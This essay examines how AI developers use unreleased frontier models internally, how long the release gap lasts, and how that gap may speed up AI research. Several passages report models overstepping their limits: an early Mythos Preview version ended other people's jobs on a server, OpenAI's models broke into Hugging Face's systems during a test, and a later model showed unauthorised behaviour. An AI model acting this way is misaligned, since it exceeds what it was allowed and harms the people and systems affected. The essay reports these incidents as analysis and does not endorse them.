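# AI companies' use of their own unreleased models, and the head start it gives in automating AI research

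## What does it mean to use a model before its release, and why might it matter for automating AI research?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it. Large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run capable models internally, and often start using new ones before their public release. Much of this use is for AI research and development, which covers the ideas, code, experiments, training runs, data and evaluation that go into building better models. A company might therefore use an unreleased model to develop its successor sooner, while customers and rivals are still using an older one. How much this matters depends on how long the company has the model to itself and how much extra research it gets done in that time. A very good model may add more research in six weeks than a mediocre one does in six months.

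The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time.

### From training to the public

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and the model learns language, facts and programming by predicting what comes next. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. People and automated graders score its behaviour on conversations and tasks, and further training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Developers usually describe this process in a system card, a published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from spring 2026, reports that the training data included text generated by other models, so older models had contributed to the new one before any employee used it.

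Developers save copies of a model, known as snapshots, during training. Staff can use a snapshot before training finishes, but they need permission and enough inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. Anthropic also makes a "helpful only" version without safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and classifiers that stop a model from helping with certain tasks.

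For example, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card, and kept training the model in the meantime. With previous models, staff could start as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the capability and safety tests that Anthropic runs during training. This time the jump in ability worried the company enough to add a 24-hour check. During the check, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's own coding agents. Research leaders then reviewed the findings and lifted the restrictions.

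The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored everyday use. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and the model ended every similar job on the server, including other people's. Anthropic adjusted the training at several points with such episodes in mind, so staff's ordinary work with the model also helped to change it. Nearly all of the serious episodes involved versions that Anthropic has since replaced.

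A release can also be limited, with access only for selected outside organisations, or general, with access for any paying customer or member of the public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview went first to the company's own staff and then to a small set of outside customers, with no general access. These stages were not fully separate, because some outside pilot users had tried earlier versions. Anthropic later made both kinds of release from one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a few trusted partners. Some customers also had early access to Fable 5, and Anthropic published their feedback at launch.

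"Before release" can therefore mean several intervals. The release gap is the time from a model's first widespread use by staff to its general release. For Mythos Preview, the gap does not begin when a small group had the model for a day, or end when partners received it in April.

Safety policy long focused on public release, the end of this interval. In January 2025 the evaluation group METR criticised the practice of testing models just before release. That timing suits cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a powerful model can do harm while only employees have access to it, because someone may steal it, an insider may misuse it, or the model may sabotage the research it is helping with. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest.

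### Two definitions of internal deployment

Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". They included exclusivity because they worried that companies might keep their most advanced systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems remained in service, and that nobody outside could then judge the systems' abilities or see what they were doing.

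Under this definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed once the first outside partner uses it, even though employees' use of it hasn't changed. Mythos Preview would have stopped counting by April 2026 at the latest, while Anthropic's staff were using it across research, model training and security.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define an internally deployed model by the work it does. Such a model performs "privileged tasks" within the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. Most of their concerns apply whether or not outsiders can also use the model. For example, an agent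 that can alter a training pipeline needs the same supervision either way. They would use the term "unreleased model" for one that only its developer, or almost only its developer, can use, and they treat the risks of such models as related but distinct.

This definition fits the research question better, but it doesn't distinguish models that give their maker an advantage from those that don't. A model that anyone can pay to use counts as internally deployed once its maker has it write training code, just as a secret model does, but only the secret model gives the maker something its rivals lack. The definition also leaves out in-house systems used for other work. Stix and colleagues mention TestGen-LLM, which Meta deployed only internally, for its Instagram and Facebook platforms. Meta had exclusive use of the system, but work on consumer apps is hard to fit into Charnock and colleagues'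 list.

Any research advantage depends on both the tasks that staff give a model and who else has access to it. It is clearer to use "internal deployment" to mean that a model is available for work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can also use it, and to use the release gap to measure how long the company has the model to itself.

### The argument for an early start

Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that develop them, and to be used there for AI research. The reasoning behind that expectation, and behind the hopes and fears about it, has six steps.

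1. The company that builds a model has it before anyone else. This is a fact about timing.
2. AI research takes place largely in software that the company controls: its code, its datasets and the experiments on its computers. This is a fact about the work, and it removes one common cause of delay.
3. Staff need no customer, licence or product launch to begin. This is again a fact about timing.
4. A company can therefore start automating AI research before the public sees the model that does it. This is a conclusion about timing, and it concerns only when the work can start.
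5. The early start makes the company's models improve faster than they otherwise would. This is a claim about effect.
6. Faster improvement produces a better model for the next round of research, which speeds up the round after that. This is a larger claim about effect.

Almost by definition, a developer has its model before anyone else does, and the lead can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. A drug company needs patients to find out whether a new compound works, but an AI company already has most of what it needs for its research on its own machines. Some law now covers internal use. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from it, but doesn't require them to wait for a permit.

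A model used before its release can still automate only part of AI research. Stix and colleagues expected automation to begin with small pieces of the research process and spread as companies handed over more. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview as a strong research assistant in February 2026. In April, the company judged that the model did not seem close to being able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

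Evidence of a model's effect on AI research takes longer to arrive. As Anthropic explained in the same system card, a model's abilities reflect the work that went into building it, which people did with the help of earlier models, so its own contribution can show up only in its successors. Anthropic did see its rate of improvement rise with Mythos Preview, but attributed the identifiable gains to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That estimate covers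 AI assistance as a whole and does not separate out the part that came from having models early.

How much the loop in the last step speeds up research depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each advance takes much more effort than the one before, a better assistant may only keep the company moving at its old speed. But if the difficulty grows slowly, the gains can build on one another, and an initial lead of a few months could widen.

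### Faster staff and faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times faster staff get work done with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster a company's models improve than at an earlier reference rate. It is smaller than the labour uplift that contributes to it because research also requires computing power. Suppose a team can now prepare four experiments in the time it once took to prepare one, but the company's chips can still run only one of them. The team can pick the most promising of the four, so it will learn faster, but not nearly four times as fast.

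A simple formula makes the point more exact. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows it from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour doubles and compute stays fixed, progress runs about 1.46 times as fast, since 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. Doubling the speed of progress without adding compute would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling labour doubles the speed of progress only if compute doubles too.

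The exponent on labour is seriously disputed. Anthropic's technical staff reported working about four times faster with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all. From this, the company estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, and said that reaching two would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it saw. That would imply an exponent on labour near 0.2 in a formula of the same shape with compute held fixed. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, whereas Greenblatt's exponent gives about 2.1. The difference depends on how far extra labour can make up for scarce computing power.

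Measuring acceleration directly requires a numerical score for how capable a model is. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic computes an internal version, the AECI, which includes private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable to the public ones. Dividing the score's recent rate of increase by an earlier rate gives an estimate of acceleration from all causes, including more staff, more chips and AI assistance.

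The head start is the extra research progress that a company makes because it uses a model before release, measured in months of progress at the reference rate. This progress should be compared with what the company could achieve using the best model already available to outsiders. A fourfold uplift over no AI therefore overstates what early access adds, because a competitor using a public model already gets part of that uplift.

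## How long have models been used inside companies before release?

Usually only the company knows how long its staff used a model before release. Among the better-documented models, outsiders know this roughly for only two, GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its general release in March 2023. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its limited release in April 2026, and for 105 days before ordinary customers could use any model of that class. Some writers give longer figures for other models, such as ten months for OpenAI's o1, but they count from an earlier event than staff use.

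### Five ways to date a gap

Five events on a model's way to the public can have a date:

1. The developer finishes pretraining.
2. Staff begin to use the model widely.
3. The developer announces the model.
4. The developer makes a limited release.
5. The developer makes a general release.

The order of these events varies, and some never happen. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release and never made it generally available. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before customers could choose it.

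The release gap runs from the second event to the fifth. Developers rarely publish the date of the second event, so writers count from whatever date they have. Counting from the end of pretraining makes the gap look longer, because engineers can do little with a model before post-training. Counting from the announcement makes the gap look shorter if staff already had the model.

The two common figures for GPT-4 differ because they count from different points. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders), a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the end of pretraining about seven months before release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card, which states that the model was available internally for six months. The figures are compatible, and the difference between them matters little for GPT-4.

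For o1, the answer depends heavily on the start date. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. But a research project is not yet a model that staff can use for their daily work. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI released it. Staff probably began using the model between November 2023 and 3 September 2024, so they could have had it for anywhere from just over a week to most of a year before release.

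Dates like METR's are easier to find than dates of staff use. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them from public documents. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list and miclchen spot-checked it, so single entries may contain errors. Each date proves that a working version of the model existed by then:

- METR had a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before the release on 7 August.
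- The UK AI Security Institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, 11 days before release, and had received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September.
- Outside experts began probing versions of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch on 13 May.

These intervals depend mostly on how early a company invites testers, and the version testers receive may differ from the one released. Staff may already have been using the model for months when testers get access. The o1 dates show how much such an interval could understate internal use, since METR's began nine days before the release and the secrecy began ten months before it.

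The training dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from one remark. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "Sonnet's training" had taken place nine to twelve months earlier, which means roughly January to April 2024. Anthropic released two models under that name, the original in June 2024 and a revised version in October. The interval from training to release was about two to five months if Amodei meant the first, or about six to nine if he meant the second. The first reading seems more natural, since the June model was the first to carry the name. Amodei did not say which model he meant, whether "training" included post-training, or when Anthropic's staff began to use the model.

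### o3, announced in December and released in April

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The details don't support the conclusion that OpenAI kept a finished model to itself for those four months, although the dates alone suggest it.

OpenAI showed the model's test results in December, before the model was for sale, though safety researchers could apply for early access. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, the model scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% using about 172 times as much computing power.

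The o3 that customers received in April was a different model from the one tested in December, which OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, according to the foundation, which runs the test. The foundation also said that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested, and that OpenAI had tuned the new model for chat and for use in products. The April model scored 41% on the same puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI therefore spent at least part of the 117 days making the model it later sold. The December model's own gap never closed, because OpenAI never put that model on general release.

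The end of the interval is also hard to date. On 2 February 2025, 44 days after the announcement, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that ran on a version of o3 to search the web and write reports. Subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan could therefore use a form of o3 well before April, but only for the tool's intended work. They could not have it write training code all day, as an OpenAI engineer perhaps could.

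Outside testing of o3 and the smaller o4-mini came late. METR said its evaluation took three weeks, though it was 15 days according to OpenAI's system card. If the testers had something close to the final model, that model existed by about late March. It may have existed earlier, but there is no reason to assume it existed in December.

None of these dates establishes when staff were using the model. The December results prove that OpenAI could run it by then, but not that its engineers were using it for their own work. A model that does best with huge amounts of computing power may be too expensive to hand to everyone. Staff could equally have been using some version since the autumn, and an announcement on 20 December fits both possibilities.

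A company's head start can depend on when outsiders learn what a model can do or on when they get access to it. OpenAI published o3's scores in December but didn't give outsiders access until April. The scores showed rivals that reasoning models could be pushed much further, and they could work towards the same result without using o3.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced another model before releasing it. The model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), published on 28 August, noted that OpenAI would not release it for months. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks before that article, so for a time even its newest product was weaker at mathematics than a model it used only internally.

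The same article makes the broader claim that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, but it gives no dates. Those months include the time a company spends testing and refining a model. The claim may well be true of that whole period, but ordinary staff may not have the model for that long.

### Mythos Preview and the models of 2026

Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and to a group of partners on 7 April. Those 42 days are the most precisely dated period of exclusive staff use for any frontier model so far. But they understate how long Anthropic had the model to itself for AI research, because the partners had to accept terms that, Anthropic said, limited them to cybersecurity. They could use the model to look for holes in their own software, but not to design a better model.

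Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as the first Mythos-class model for general use. The release came 105 days after staff started using Mythos Preview and 63 days after that model's limited release.

The 105 days are not a true release gap either, because staff and customers got different models. Anthropic called Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, two configurations of a new model, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the pair as an update of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's description is right, Mythos Preview has never had a general release, and Fable 5 has its own gap, whose start is unknown. The 105 days still measure how long staff had a model of this class while ordinary customers had none. Anthropic's staff presumably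 moved on to the new model before 9 June, so by then they may already have had something better than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, soon after its release, under a US government directive. Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reported on 2 July that it had returned with new guardrails. If a company's own staff keep working with a model during such a withdrawal, the company again has sole use of it until customers regain access.

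No date is known for when staff began using the more ordinary models of the same period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to its system card, which Pistillo quotes, the company put several snapshots into provisional use during the last stage of training, and a growing number of staff adopted them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received a first version on 24 January, 12 days before release, so late snapshots existed by that date.

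When use grows gradually like this, there may be no single day on which it became widespread. One team might try a snapshot in the first week, ten teams a later one in the third, and the whole company a near-final version just before launch. The gap between widespread use and release could be several weeks or a few days, depending on which of these stages counts as widespread. Mythos Preview has an exact date because widespread use began when the 24-hour check ended.

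Pistillo found similar statements about two more models. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before releasing it, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a non-final version. Neither quotation includes a date. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model later that month. Near-final versions therefore existed at least a week or so before customers had them.

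Claude Fable 5.2 went on general release on 9 November 2026. Only authorised organisations could use its twin, Mythos 5.2, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that during testing before release, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such migrations move a large body of code from one system to another, so staff were using the models for engineering work as well as testing them. This source also gives no start date for internal use.

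### Models that have not come out

Companies use some models internally without planning to release them. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased "Model 2". Staff were using it "heavily" alongside Mythos 5 for work that included coding and agentic tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

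Staff seem to have had Model 2 by the middle of July, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to the models that the report covers as the "July 15th models". They were certainly using it by 14 August, when Axios wrote about it.

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, from 5 November, still listed Model 2 as unreleased. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), describes the list, which is in an appendix. It contains four models that Anthropic had never released:

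- one that finished training in 2022
- Model 2, which finished in July 2026
- Model 3, which finished in August or September
- Model 4, which finished in September or October

By then, Model 2's gap had lasted at least 83 days, counting from the Axios article, or about 113 days if staff had the model by 15 July. Both are longer than Mythos Preview's 42 days.

Anthropic staff were already using Model 4 in October. It scored 178.6 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability scale, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the company's highest-scoring public model. Four days after METR published its list, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. One of the numbered models might have been an early version of it, in which case that gap closed within weeks. Some commentators have guessed instead that Model 3 is a rumoured Mythos 5.5.

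METR's list of four models may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report refers to two internal models, and one of them, Model 1, is not on METR's list. Model 1 may have been released under another name.

A company gains from exclusive use of a model only while that model is better than the best public one. The model from 2022 has been inside Anthropic for four years, longer than any other on the list, but anyone can now pay to use a far better one. The advantage from a model such as Model 2 could end when a different model is released, even though Model 2's gap would still be recorded as open.

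### Has the gap grown or shrunk?

These are the dates for each model. An empty cell means that the date is unknown or that the event has not happened.

| Model | Training ended | Staff use began | Announced before release | Limited release | General release | Known interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 (pretraining) | about Sept 2022 | | | Mar 2023 | about 6 months from staff use, 7 from pretraining | Pistillo; Buck and Anders |
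| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jan–Apr 2024 (inferred) | | | | June 2024; revised Oct 2024 | 2–5 or 6–9 months from training | Amodei's remark |
| o1 | | | | | Sept 2024 | about 10 months from Q* | Buck and Anders |
| o3 | | | 20 Dec 2024 | | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 days from announcement | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | | | July 2025 | | | still inside on 28 Aug 2025 | AI Frontiers |
| GPT-5 | | | | | 7 Aug 2025 | 28 days from METR's first access | miclchen |
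| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 days from Apollo's first access | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 Feb 2026 | | 7 Apr 2026 | | 42 days from staff use to limited release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | | | | | Apr 2026 | under a month from SecureBio's first test | miclchen |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | | | 9 June 2026 | 105 days from staff use of Mythos Preview | Axios |
| Model 2 | July 2026 | by 14 Aug 2026 | | | | at least 83 days, open on 5 Nov | Axios; 新智元 |
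| Model 4 | Sept–Oct 2026 | by Oct 2026 | | | | open on 5 Nov | 新智元 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | | | 9 Nov 2026 | | Anthropic |

GPT-4 is the only model with both a rough date for when staff began using it and a general release, and the gap was six months. The nearest comparison is the 105 days between the start of staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. This suggests that the gap has shrunk, but two figures from two companies are too few to show a trend, and the second figure spans two different models.

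Buck and Anders believe the gaps have shrunk. They think companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, mainly because of competition, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. They also guessed that people working at a frontier company know about as much as well-connected outsiders will know two and a half months later, and the company staff they asked gave a similar median answer. That estimate covers knowledge of safety work, model abilities and training methods, but not the benefit of using new models for research.

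Their view is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is thin. Their two examples of long gaps are GPT-4 and o1, which people remember partly because the gaps were long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between them, took two to five months from training to release on the more natural reading of Amodei's remark, which is not obviously longer than current gaps. If the dates were known for more models from 2023 and 2024, the gaps in that period might look much like those today.

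The choice of cases can also make the gaps look too short. A table of released models leaves out every model that never came out, and those have the longest gaps. Studies of patient survival have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end, because leaving them out makes the average survival time too short. Model 2 is a case of this kind, because its gap is known only to have lasted at least 83 days.

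The longer list of unreleased models in 2026 also does not prove that companies have begun to hold more back. Outsiders learned about these models largely because Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR unusual access to its data. Without these disclosures, outsiders would probably not know about Model 2. Anthropic was already keeping at least one model to itself in 2022, and other companies may have done the same without anyone finding out.

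Leaving out internal models can change other conclusions too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimated speedup in progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. An estimate of the release gap based only on public models could be wrong for the same reason.

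AI Frontiers expected the gap between internal and public abilities to widen, since a company with a model that speeds up research has good reason to keep it from competitors. Anthropic's use of Model 2 partly fits that prediction, because staff relied heavily on a model that the company had no plan to sell. But Anthropic describes such models as a normal by-product of research, and it kept selling strong ones. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which all came out between June and November 2026. Frequent releases limit how old the best public model can be, but not how good the internal one is.

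For models that companies intend to sell, the gap between staff access and customer access is probably shorter now than it was for GPT-4. The evidence is weak and comes almost entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. For models that companies never intend to sell, there is no earlier record to compare with.

A shorter wait before release can give a company as large an advantage if its models are improving faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, the 105 days from the first staff use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 would hold about as much progress as 210 days at the earlier rate, or roughly seven months. That is slightly longer than OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 before its release. The comparison is crude because the earlier rate comes from a different company and from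 a period after GPT-4's release.

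## Why do companies hold models back, and what makes them release?

A company may hold a model back because it considers the model unsafe to sell, lacks the chips to serve it, or wants to keep it from competitors, or because the government has asked it to. It releases models because it needs revenue and because rivals will otherwise take its customers. A delay adds to the company's head start in research only if staff can use the model in the meantime, for example while the company builds safeguards for the public. If a pause also stops internal work, it postpones the release without giving staff any extra use of the model.

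### Safety testing and unfinished safeguards

Before releasing a model, a company tests it for dangerous abilities, trains it to refuse certain requests and checks whether determined users can get round the refusals. A public release requires more of this work than internal use does, because a company knows who its employees are and can monitor what they do, while almost anyone can open a customer account. A model can therefore be ready for staff well before it is ready for the public.

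In tests, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of this ability. Defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw, so the company could not easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that defenders would benefit first.

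According to the system card, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities. Anthropic assessed the model under that policy and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Another company with the same test results might have released it.

Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to prepare safeguards for later models. Fable 5 then went on sale with such safeguards, which suggests that the lack of them was a large part of why Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview for research, because the company was mainly worried about what outsiders would do with it.

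Safety concerns also slowed internal work at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company paused some work on an upcoming model, Astra, and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It also cites a July incident in which OpenAI's models, during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

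In late September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The same persistence that helps a model fix a bug does harm when the model lacks permission to proceed. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Such a pause slows a company's progress because it postpones the next model, even if staff keep the current one.

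Outside testing probably adds little to the release gap at present. Some testers now get days with a model before release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Companies give this access voluntarily, so testers can't easily demand more time. METR has called for tests before widespread internal use, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm even earlier, during training or internal tests. If companies had models tested before staff used them widely, staff would get them later, and the release gap could shrink even if testing took longer.

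### What 25 researchers expected

Companies say less about commercial reasons for delaying a release than about safety reasons. Much of the evidence on commercial reasons comes from an interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through a search for papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through workshops at machine learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had worked at one before, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

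The interviewers asked what companies would do with AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research. Twenty participants gave a clear answer:

- Ten expected companies to keep such models internal.
- Four expected companies to release them to the public.
- Six expected something in between, such as different choices at different companies.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, reporting that 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. Field and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, but the figures seem to measure different things. The ten are people whose overall prediction was internal use, out of the 20 with a clear position. The 17 are people who expected a shift in that direction, out of everyone interviewed, and their answers could include use by governments.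 A researcher who thinks companies will sell a weak version and keep the strong one would fit among the 17 but not the ten. Such mixed predictions can't explain the whole difference, because the ten and the six in between make only 16, so at least one of the 17 must have expected public release or given no clear answer to the narrower question.

Participants also gave reasons, and the paper counts how many transcripts contain each one:

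| Reason | Points towards | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | internal use | 10 |
| Security and the spread of capabilities | internal use | 6 |
| Financial pressure | release | 10 |
| Government intervention | release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | release | 6 |
| Value of specialised uses outside the company | release | 4 |
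| Secrets getting out anyway | release | 3 |

These numbers count the participants who raised each reason in conversation, not everyone who agreed with it. Three mentioned leaks, but the other 22 did not necessarily think secrets would hold. Many participants gave reasons on both sides.

The sample is too small and too selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Ten of the 20 participants who gave clear answers expected internal use. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from about 27% to 73% of researchers expecting it. This sample was far from random, since most of the people invited did not take part and ten participants came through personal networks. Field alone drew up the list of reasons, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants by their expectations. The team did not check whether a second reader would classify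 the reasons the same way.

The study is more useful as a list of motives suggested by people who know the industry, 11 of whom had worked inside a frontier company. It can show that such people take competition and scarce chips seriously as reasons to delay a release, but not that either one delayed a particular model.

### Chips, copying and competitors

A company can't use the same chip to serve customers and run a research agent at the same time. A new model is often expensive to run, so a company may have to choose between giving staff generous access and giving customers any access. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, the company would have to charge customers ten times what the computing cost to gain as much from selling it as from using it for research.

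The ratio is a guess, and it can't hold for every chip. Staff will run their most promising experiments first, so each further batch of chips adds less to the research. At some point the company earns more by selling the remaining capacity, and it can spend the money on more chips later. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes a possible "incentive flip", after which a company would gain more from keeping a model that speeds up research than from selling it. Anthropic's frequent releases in 2026 suggest that most of its models had not reached that point.

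Some documentary evidence suggests that shortages of computing power delay releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or the UK late or not at all. The report attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes, including a lack of computing power. But it compares these markets with the United States, so it can't detect a shortage that delays a model everywhere at once.

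Companies may also fear that rivals will copy a model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival pays for access, collects a large number of answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them. If the company keeps the model internal, rivals can't collect its answers.

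One participant, a PhD student, expected companies to keep their largest models internal and distil them into cheaper models for sale. Rivals could then copy only the weaker model. The smaller model would also use fewer chips per customer, so a company might do this just to save money. Outsiders who see only the product can't tell which motive mattered more.

Without copying a model, a rival's engineers could use it to write training code, run experiments or find faults in their own systems, much as the developer's staff do. If the model makes AI research faster, selling it speeds up competitors' research too. This is probably why competitive advantage came up in more transcripts than any other reason for holding models back.

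A limited release can bring in customers while keeping competitors from using the model for their own research. Anthropic's cybersecurity-only terms for Mythos Preview had roughly this effect. Anthropic gave security as its reason, and there is no evidence that it also wanted to keep the model from rival researchers. But a company that did want this could have chosen the same terms, so it is hard to infer a company's motives from how it limits a release.

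### Revenue, investors and rivals' launches

Frontier models are expensive to train and run, and an internal model brings in no revenue directly. A startup founder in the interview study thought people overestimate the chance that companies will keep their best models secret. The founder argued that even if researchers think mostly about superintelligence, the companies have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year, and investors want to see revenue grow.

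A company can impress investors without releasing a model, for instance by publishing test results early, as OpenAI did with o3. But customers pay for access, and a company that keeps announcing models it doesn't sell will eventually have to explain where the revenue will come from. Some participants thought a laboratory inside a large technology company could afford to keep models internal for longer than a small company, because the parent has other income.

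A company may release a model sooner than it would have chosen to because a rival has launched a comparable one. While a company has the only model of its kind, withholding it keeps a useful tool from everyone else. Once a rival sells something similar, others can buy that instead, and the company that waits loses customers without protecting much of an advantage. This pressure also makes it hard for one company to slow down for safety. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and has proposed common safety thresholds for the industry.

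Developers also learn from their users. Lawyers, doctors and engineers try things that AI researchers would not think of, and their complaints help the company decide what to fix in the next model. Ordinary use can reveal problems that tests miss, as it did with Mythos Preview. A participant from a frontier company said that AI companies know far less about most fields than the people who work in them, so they have much to gain from selling their models to those people.

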